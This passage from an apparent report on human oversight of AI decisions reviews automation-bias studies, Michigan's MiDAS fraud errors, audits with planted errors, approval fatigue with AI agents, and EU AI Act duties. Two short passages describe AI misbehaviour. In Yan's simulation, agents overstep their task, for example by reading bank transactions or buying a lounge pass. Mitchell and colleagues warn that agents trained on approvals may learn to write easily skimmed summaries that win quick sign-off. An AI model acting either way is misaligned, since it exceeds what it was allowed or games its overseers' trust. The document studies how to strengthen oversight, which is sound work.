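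*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the scores, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

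These results supply both rates in the formula. The inexperienced radiologists caught 20 percent of the wrong suggestions and departed from 20 percent of the right ones. If 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would have raised the error rate to 38 percent, and the very experienced ones would have reduced it to 29 percent. The results show that experience can weaken automation bias without removing it. The figures do not carry over directly to practice, because no hospital would buy a system that was wrong so often, and an exact score is easier to get wrong than a yes-or-no answer.

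People may not notice that an AI has influenced them. In the knee experiment, the AI had led clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis in 132 of the 290 errors that remained. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers later interviewed denied that it had misled them. A reviewer could likewise testify sincerely to having formed an independent view and be wrong.

A biased AI can make human reviewers less accurate even when it explains its predictions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan found that a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when it also explained its predictions.

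### Vigilance and skill

A reviewer's catch rate can also change during a day or over several months. People become less alert when they watch for something that rarely happens, an effect called vigilance decline. Anthropic's testers, for example, blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. As software improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers find it harder to stay alert for them.

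In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used AI software to look for findings that radiologists had missed in 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software flagged 5,289 of them. A radiologist working for the software company checked the flags, spending about three seconds on each on average, and judged that 47 pointed to something clinically relevant. The hospitals' own radiologists agreed in 35 of those cases.

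A reviewer who dismisses 99 percent of flags has good reason to work quickly, and many of the false flags were obvious. But the hospitals' radiologists did not re-examine the 5,242 flags that the first reviewer had dismissed, so nobody knows how many were real findings. An insurer whose employee clicks through refusals at the same speed would have a similar problem, because a low number of corrections could mean either that the software is good or that the employee has stopped checking.

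Workload also affects accuracy. The radiologists in the rib study correctly assessed 41 percent of fractures and suspected fractures in reports from 9 to 11 a.m., their busiest period, and 64 percent in reports from the next two hours. The AI's results did not vary significantly with time of day. If reviewers follow the same pattern, a patient's chance of having an error corrected depends partly on when the file arrives, which an average catch rate will not show.

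Over time, people may lose skills they stop practising. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, 1,443 in all. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link with AI remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

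Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, so something else may also have changed, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal", so the evidence for skill loss is mixed. Still, three months is a short time for a fall of this size, and an insurer that measures its reviewers' catch rate only once, just after installing the software, would miss a similar decline.

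### Overriding the wrong cases

A reviewer can avoid automation bias by disagreeing with the software often, but this helps only if the reviewer disagrees when the software is wrong. Suppose a reviewer overrides 45 percent of recommendations at random. The catch rate and the wrong-override rate are then both 45 percent. If the software alone has a 5 percent error rate, review raises it to about 46 percent. Random overrides raise the error rate whenever the software is right more than half the time.

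The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, tested whether reviewers correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

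About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues warned the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups followed their AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, so the warning made little difference. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the AI's advice about half the time, so the professionals were hardly approving its advice automatically. Although they often disagreed with the AI, they did not prevent it from causing discrimination.

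The professionals' own preferences explain part of this. Before they saw any applicants, 60 percent said they preferred Germans and 51 percent said they preferred men. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because people also overrode fair recommendations to suit their own preferences. Pay mattered too, because the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92 percent compared with 85 percent), which gave professionals who wanted to earn more a reason to follow it. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

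A reviewer's catch rate depends on what counts as an error. If an insurer rewards reviewers for low treatment costs, they may be good at catching mistaken approvals and poor at catching mistaken refusals. An override rate, whether 20 or 40 percent, would not show this difference.

### What the experiments show on average

An insurer deciding whether to add a reviewer to its existing software needs to know whether the two together do better than the software alone. Many experiments instead measure whether people do better with AI than without it.

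*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average results in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the insurer's employee does.

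Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis may contain mistakes. The results also varied widely between experiments. Even so, the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

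The averages in the 2024 analysis combine two opposite results. The combination of person and AI outperformed both by 0.46 when the person was the stronger one, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same screen and the same kind of participants for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time, people 45 percent and the two together 31 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was also wrong 27 percent of the time, but people were wrong only 19 percent of the time and the two together 10 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

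These experiments may underestimate what practised reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. The insurer's employee rarely hears what happened to a patient after a refusal, so their working conditions are closer to those of the less successful studies.

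The MASAI breast-screening trial, with nearly 106,000 women, is far larger than any of these experiments and took place in ordinary care. Its software routed the mammograms and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Gommers and colleagues report that screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women who did not have cancer. The trial is strong evidence that AI improved the radiologists' work. But because radiologists read the scans in both groups, it can't show how much they improved on AI alone, so it wouldn't support a company's defense of its human reviewers.

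### A reviewer weaker than the system

In more and more fields, the person checking the AI is worse at the task than the AI. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

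A physician who replaced each of the system's emergency diagnoses with their own would raise the error rate from 20 to 53 percent. But a reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still reduce errors by overriding it rarely and for good reasons. With an error rate of 20 percent, review reduces errors as long as the catch rate is more than four times the wrong-override rate. For example, a physician who changed 2 percent of the correct diagnoses would need to catch more than 8 percent of the wrong ones.

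The knee experiment shows that this can happen. Its 15 clinicians without training in sports medicine were right 79 percent of the time by themselves, well below the AI's 91 percent. With the AI's help they reached 95.5 percent, which was better than the AI alone. The rib study had a similar result. The AI by itself found 583 of 826 fractures and raised 21 false alarms, while junior radiologists using it found 601 and raised one. Pairs of radiologists without AI had found only 421. (That last comparison may flatter the AI, because the pairs' results came from everyday hospital reports, and a busy radiologist may not mention an old, healed fracture.)

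These successes go against the average in the 2024 analysis, where people lowered the performance of an AI that was better than they were. This may be because a weaker reviewer helps when the AI makes mistakes that a person can recognise, such as taking a shadow for a fracture. The participants who judged hotel reviews may not have had this advantage, since a fake review can look normal to a person. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) reports a related limit from a simulation, in which hiding some of the AI's poorer predictions from the human improved their joint results when the human was the stronger partner, but showing all of them was better when the AI was stronger.

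A weaker reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. The insurer's employee could phone the hospital and learn that the patient's husband, listed in the file as her carer, died last month. This advantage shrinks as systems become able to ask questions and order tests themselves, as MAI-DxO did in its simulated cases. A reviewer who has only the same information as the software, and is worse at interpreting it, seems unlikely to catch its errors.

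Dividing the work may suit such a pair better than having one check the other. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies may have differed in other ways. For example, the employee could find out about the patient's home and wishes and leave the prediction of recovery to the software.

### Michigan's fraud findings

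Few organisations publish error rates for decisions made with and without human involvement. Michigan's unemployment agency did so after wrongly accusing tens of thousands of people of fraud through its MiDAS system between October 2013 and August 2015.

The well-known 93 percent error rate comes from the state's first review of 22,427 cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades gives the number of wrong findings as 20,965. The state then reviewed the rest, and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports the final results it announced. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had started and an investigator had then taken part in.

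The figures cover only people whom the agency had penalised, so they don't show that the investigators removed about half of the errors. Accusations that an investigator looked into and dropped would not be among the 22,589 cases. If 85 percent of the accusations in both groups were wrong at the start, and investigators never dropped a sound one, they would have had to drop about 86 percent of the wrong accusations to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 percent. But if the agency referred its less certain cases to staff, the investigators could have caught a far smaller share of the wrong accusations.

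The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's reasons for reversing fraud determinations are more informative than the percentages it reversed. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals among the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over three months. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have worked and claimed at the same time. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

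In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency contacted the person and obtained new information. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had already included contact with the claimant, so that first contact had evidently not been enough. In 5 percent, the agency found that it had never overpaid the person, which a careful investigator might have noticed from the file.

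Some people whose findings were reversed may have broken the rules even though the agency could not prove it. When the agency had relied on averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record, and employers often did not. But the agency had accused these people on evidence that could not support the charge, and its staff had let the accusations stand. An investigator who accepted averaged wages as proof of fraud could have checked every calculation in the file and still approved the accusation.

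## What a reviewer needs in order to catch errors

Michigan's investigators needed week-by-week payroll records to judge an accusation properly, and an insurer's reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the software. The reviewer must know enough to judge that evidence, have time to do so, have the authority to overrule the software without being penalised, and find out later which decisions were right.

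### The working parts of a review

In the stroke case, if the same software wrote both the recommendation and the summary, both can contain the same mistake, and the employee can only check that the recommendation follows from the summary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify, so a physiotherapist's note that takes ten minutes to find may be little more useful than a missing one. The insurer can track how often reviewers open the medical record before deciding. It can also test them with files in which only the medical record shows that the refusal is wrong.

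Competence gives some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak spots that bulge from an artery, on brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable 63 percent of the time without the AI and 23 percent of the time with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 percent with or without the AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. In the earlier mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect in radiography, where wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and 9.6 points among students.

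Competent review can also work well. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of an AI model's responses. They usually spotted such statements, and the model and cardiologist together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists counted the false statements themselves, so the 6.5 percent probably leaves out any they missed.

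*"Human in the Loop" in AI risk management*, an article by the insurance broker Marsh, points out that a reviewer must know the subject to check accuracy and the rules to check legal compliance. An insurer can test reviewers' subject knowledge by giving them files that the software got wrong, without showing them the software's answer.

Better evidence takes longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people approved or denied actions proposed by an AI system. The median decision took 16 seconds when they saw a short description and 39 seconds when they saw the full history. Reviewers who lack time tend to rely on whatever they can read fastest, which is usually the recommendation. If an insurer adds the medical record to the screen without reducing the caseload, reviewers may therefore not read it.

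Mitchell and colleagues suggest two warning signs: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and review times that do not rise with the complexity of the case. If a four-page file and a 200-page file both take 40 seconds, the reviewer can't have read the longer one. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was doing something else.

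A reviewer without authority can notice an error and still have to let it through, as many advisers in the Polish job centres did. The insurer can measure authority by the share of attempted overrides that take effect, how many people must agree to each one, and how long that takes. If supervisors cancel nine in ten overrides, the reviewer has little authority. Supervisors may be right to cancel some of them, so someone independent should check a sample of the cancelled overrides.

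Most reviewers also rarely learn what happened to the patient, so they have no reason to stop repeating a mistake. Partial feedback can be worse than none, because reviewers who hear about every payment that the finance department considers wasteful, but never about patients who gave up on treatment, will learn to refuse more often. The insurer can track how often and how soon reviewers learn the correct answer to a past case.

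### The cost of disagreeing

Even a reviewer with full authority may not override the system if doing so is risky or tedious. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one factor that undermines oversight. Reviewers may also hesitate if their disagreement with the system is permanently recorded.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session, the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four cancers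 "normal" and eight patients without cancer "abnormal".

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was a false "normal" | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI result was a false "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

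The radiologists almost never missed the four cancers when they worked without AI, but they missed them a third of the time when the AI gave a wrong result that they believed would stay on file. When they believed the result would be deleted, they recommended fewer unnecessary scans. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result seems legally safer to radiologists.

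The experiment was small. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of the six radiologists, who had partly seen through the cover story, so the figures for missed cancers come from 20 readings per session. The participants also knew they could not be sued, so a permanent record might have a stronger effect in a hospital.

Patients and regulators may need the software's recommendations, so an insurer can't solve this problem by deleting them, but it can make overriding them as easy as approving them. To check for a hidden penalty for overriding, it can compare the paperwork each choice requires and see whether reviewers who override more often get worse appraisals even when their overrides are correct. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces part of people's over-reliance on AI to the incentives in the usual set-up, and reports that changing those incentives reduced over-reliance and improved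 results.

People may find it easier to overrule a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI as first reader (80.8 percent) than with a human (85.0 percent).

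### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the influence that the first answer a person sees has on their judgment.

Making a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation seems to help most when the reviewer is confident in that decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People with the least confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 82 percent of the time, and those with the most confidence switched 36 percent of the time. The analysis accounted for whether each answer was correct, so accuracy alone does not explain why confident people switched less. However, it was not planned in advance and covered only 27 people. Still, an employee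 who has to enter a hurried guess before seeing the recommendation will probably abandon that guess easily.

The participants in the radiography study also answered before they saw the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback still made them less accurate. But because the researchers had the first answers, they could measure the drop in accuracy. An insurer could ask reviewers for a first decision on a random tenth of its files, which would cost less than asking for one on every file, and count how often they give up a correct decision after seeing the software's.

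### Showing error rates and explanations

A reviewer can't tell from an AI's overall error rate which of its answers to doubt. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists roughly how accurate each supposed AI program was, and the radiologists still followed the programs' mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

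Information about the individual case appears to work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make decisions with an AI. When people saw how confident the AI was in each answer, they relied on it less when it was wrong and agreed with it more when it was right. This helps only if the AI's stated confidence closely matches how often it is right.

Explanations have a weaker record of helping reviewers catch errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients on their own, then saw a language model's answer, and then saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians often did no better after seeing it than before, and sometimes did worse. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do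 not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

One likely reason is that a fluent explanation gives the reviewer grounds to agree but no quick way to check it. The phrase "limited potential for recovery", for example, sounds medical but may only restate the recommendation. With a link to the physiotherapist's note, the employee can see in a few seconds whether the claim is true.

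The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment missed fewer cancers when they had the boxes, but the boxes may not have helped by explaining the AI's output. They appeared only on X-rays that the AI labelled "abnormal", so they can't have pointed to the cancers it had labelled "normal". Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have saved effort on other X-rays and left the radiologists more attention for those labelled "normal". The session with boxes also always came last, so practice may have helped.

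### Justification, rotation and workload caps

Making reviewers explain themselves might force them to think. *Engaging with AI* tested a mild version of this by asking people reflective questions about the AI's suggestion. The questions prompted more critical thinking, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made little difference either.

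If an insurer requires reasons, it should require them for approvals as well as overrides. Otherwise, disagreeing with the system takes more work than agreeing with it. The insurer could ask the reviewer to cite the page of the medical record that supports the decision, so that an auditor can check it. A reviewer who enters the same phrase in hundreds of files is probably not reading them.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, shared shifts and alternating between work with and without AI. The results from Anthropic's testers and the Beijing radiologists suggest that long sessions and busy hours do harm, but they don't show that a break restores attention, or how many files a day is too many. The insurer could test a limit of 40 files a day by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to it and comparing the two groups' catch rates.

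Rotation also keeps reviewers practising the skill they need to check the software, because they regularly decide files without it. This gives the insurer an up-to-date measure of how well they decide unaided.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Suppose two insurers each have reviewers check 1,000 refusals recommended by software. The first insurer's software makes 10 errors and the second's makes 90, and the reviewers at each insurer catch nine. If they override no correct refusals, both insurers have an override rate of 0.9 percent, but the first sends out one wrongful refusal and the second sends out 81.

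To tell review from rubber-stamping, the insurer needs measurements that would differ between the two.

| Measurement | Careful reviewer, excellent software | Inattentive reviewer, poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Low | Low |
| Time per file | Longer for complex files | Similar for every file |
| Use of the medical record | More frequent when the stakes are high | Rare |
| Written reasons | Refer to facts in the file | Repeat stock phrases |
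| Independent re-review of random files | Finds few errors | Finds many errors |
| Planted errors | Reviewer catches most | Reviewer misses most |

Time, clicks and written reasons are only indirect signs of attention. A reviewer can open a record without reading it, and reviewers who know that the insurer counts clicks may click more. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

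Independent re-review is more direct, since it shows how many errors got past the reviewer. But when the software is good, errors are rare, and the insurer may have to re-review thousands of files to find enough to calculate a catch rate. Planting errors avoids this problem because the insurer decides how many there are.

### How planted errors work

To plant an error, the insurer takes a file in which the treatment is clearly covered, attaches a recommendation to refuse it, and puts the file in the ordinary queue. The system must hold back the refusal letter if the reviewer approves the recommendation. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its test with dangerous commands. It changed only the text that testers saw, so nothing harmful ran if they approved it.

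Suppose the insurer plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 20. The estimated catch rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent. Fifty cases are only a sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) = 0.40 ± 0.14

or about 26 to 54 percent. If the insurer repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true catch rate.

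This result is enough to reject a claim that the reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, but not enough to tell whether they catch 30 percent or 50. Halving the margin of error to seven points would take 200 planted errors. The calculation also treats the 50 results as independent. If a few weak reviewers account for most of the misses, the real uncertainty is greater. The insurer should be especially careful about judging individual reviewers, because if one catches two errors out of five, a method suited to small samples gives an interval of about 12 to 77 percent.

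Once the insurer knows the catch rate, it can interpret the override rate. Suppose these reviewers also corrected nine real errors in 1,000 refusals. If they caught 40 percent of the real errors, as they did with the planted ones, there were about 22 or 23 real errors (9 ÷ 0.4), and 13 or 14 wrongful refusals went out. If they had caught 90 percent of the planted errors, the same nine corrections would suggest that only one wrongful refusal went out.

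If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the estimated catch rate will be too high. The insurer can copy mistakes found through appeals and re-reviews, though these may also be easier to catch than average, because someone noticed them. It should also include refusals it knows are correct, because a reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch all 50 planted errors but also make many wrong overrides.

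Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If the insurer punished reviewers for each miss, reviewers might override the AI too often to protect themselves.

### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as email and databases, and may ask permission for some of them. An insurer's agent might collect the stroke patient's records, compare them with the policy, update the claim, write the refusal letter and send it. A person who approves these steps one by one makes many more decisions than an employee who reviews a single recommendation.

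The result is often approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests for permission. According to Anthropic, which makes the tool, 62 percent have at some point turned the requests off or told the tool not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that people also stop reading carefully at Cursor, another maker of programming tools. Both companies offer automatic checks as an alternative, so both have an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

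Independent research supports this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half reported reading requests carefully, 21 percent reported approving them by default, and 34 percent reported becoming less careful over time. People may not like to admit carelessness, so the true figures could be worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

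Even an attentive person can also find some requests hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

A reviewer can also lose track of the context. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer remembers the original instruction and knows where the file's contents came from.

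Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval screen with 80 volunteers. With a short description of the next action, people approved 55 percent of unsafe requests. Adding the exact technical details lowered this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 33 percent. Using the same information to explain the combined effect of those steps lowered it to 24 percent, though this last improvement is uncertain because the groups were small. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 92 to 86 percent, so people were slightly more cautious overall as well as better at spotting problems.

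Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals from tired reviewers could also affect how agents are trained. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of success and trains the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve quickly. An insurer that shares its approval data with the software company could unknowingly contribute to this.

### Batches, limits and reversible actions

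Asking reviewers fewer, larger questions can reduce fatigue. With batching, the agent completes a meaningful unit of work and presents all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they relate. With plan-level approval, the reviewer approves the whole plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, even though an agent may depart from its plan.

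A reviewer can catch such departures at checkpoints during the work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end. The insurer's agent could stop after gathering the records, so the employee can see what is missing, and again before anything leaves the company.

Limits on an agent's scope reduce the number of questions by settling some in advance. A common limit is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can work freely but can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent. The paper also notes that automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

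Reviewers who receive fewer approval requests may also catch fewer errors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the seven. Another group first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. This group received an average of 10.9 requests and blocked 40 percent of the seven.

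This group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision until the agent asked. When it asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it two thirds of the time, perhaps because having set the rules made them feel protected. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than in a fully randomised experiment. The result still suggests that an insurer should set firm limits itself, for example by making the agent unable to send a refusal, rather than depend on each employee to deny permission every time.

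The insurer can also distinguish actions by how easily it can undo them. In the formula for the escalation threshold, an easily reversed action has a low cost of error, so the agent can take it without review at a higher level of risk. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check because the user can see and reverse those edits later. Practitioners seem to think similarly. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98 percent were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of access, and 69 percent were less willing to let it delete them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

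The insurer can sometimes make an action reversible by changing the order of the work. Once the stroke patient receives a refusal letter, the family may cancel the rehabilitation place, and a correction a week later may not get it back. If the agent instead holds its letters in a queue until the next morning, an employee can review the day's refusals together, with the medical records open, and withdraw a mistaken one before the patient sees it.

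## Laws that require human review, and what counts as review

Some laws require a company to provide human review, some exempt a company from a rule if a person is sufficiently involved, and others give the affected person a right to human review. Each law has its own test of what counts as human review, so a reviewer who meets one law's test can fail another's.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. This group includes many medical devices. The second covers stand-alone systems whose provider intends them for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, border control or credit scoring of individuals.

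Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five abilities that the system must give those people "as appropriate and proportionate". A bank that uses software to score loan applicants illustrates each one.

Ability (a) is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The loan officer should know, for example, that the software was trained mainly on data from salaried employees and may score self-employed people inaccurately. Someone should also notice if refusals double after an update.

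Ability (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. Legislation rarely names a specific psychological weakness like this. But awareness may not help much, since the warning in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment made little difference.

Ability (c) is to interpret the output correctly. A loan officer who sees a score of 620 needs to know whether it means a 5 percent or a 15 percent chance of default.

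Ability (d) is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters when the software has already acted, for instance by sending a refusal. Article 14 does not mention penalties for disagreeing with the system, so a bank could give its officers an override button and then lower their performance ratings for using it.

Ability (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state. For the bank, a safe state might mean that applications wait in a queue for a person to review them. Software that refused every applicant after someone pressed "stop" would probably not qualify.

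Article 14 specifies what a person must be able to do, but it sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum caseload. A provider could therefore meet it with well-designed software even if the reviewers at a particular bank catch almost none of its errors.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require a human in the loop, so a person on the loop may be enough. The clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

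### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements are similar to the working conditions that make a reviewer effective. The Act does not define "support", but it could reasonably include enough time and access to the applicant's documents.

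A job title is poor evidence that a reviewer has the necessary competence or authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often assume an organisational chart satisfies Article 26. A chart can show that a loan officer reports to the head of credit, but not whether the officer knows how to read a payslip or has the authority to overturn a score.

The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Reviewers can therefore create further duties for their employer. Suppose officers keep reversing refusals of applicants with foreign diplomas. Once the bank sees the pattern, correcting the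 individual files may no longer be enough. (Banks can satisfy the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.)

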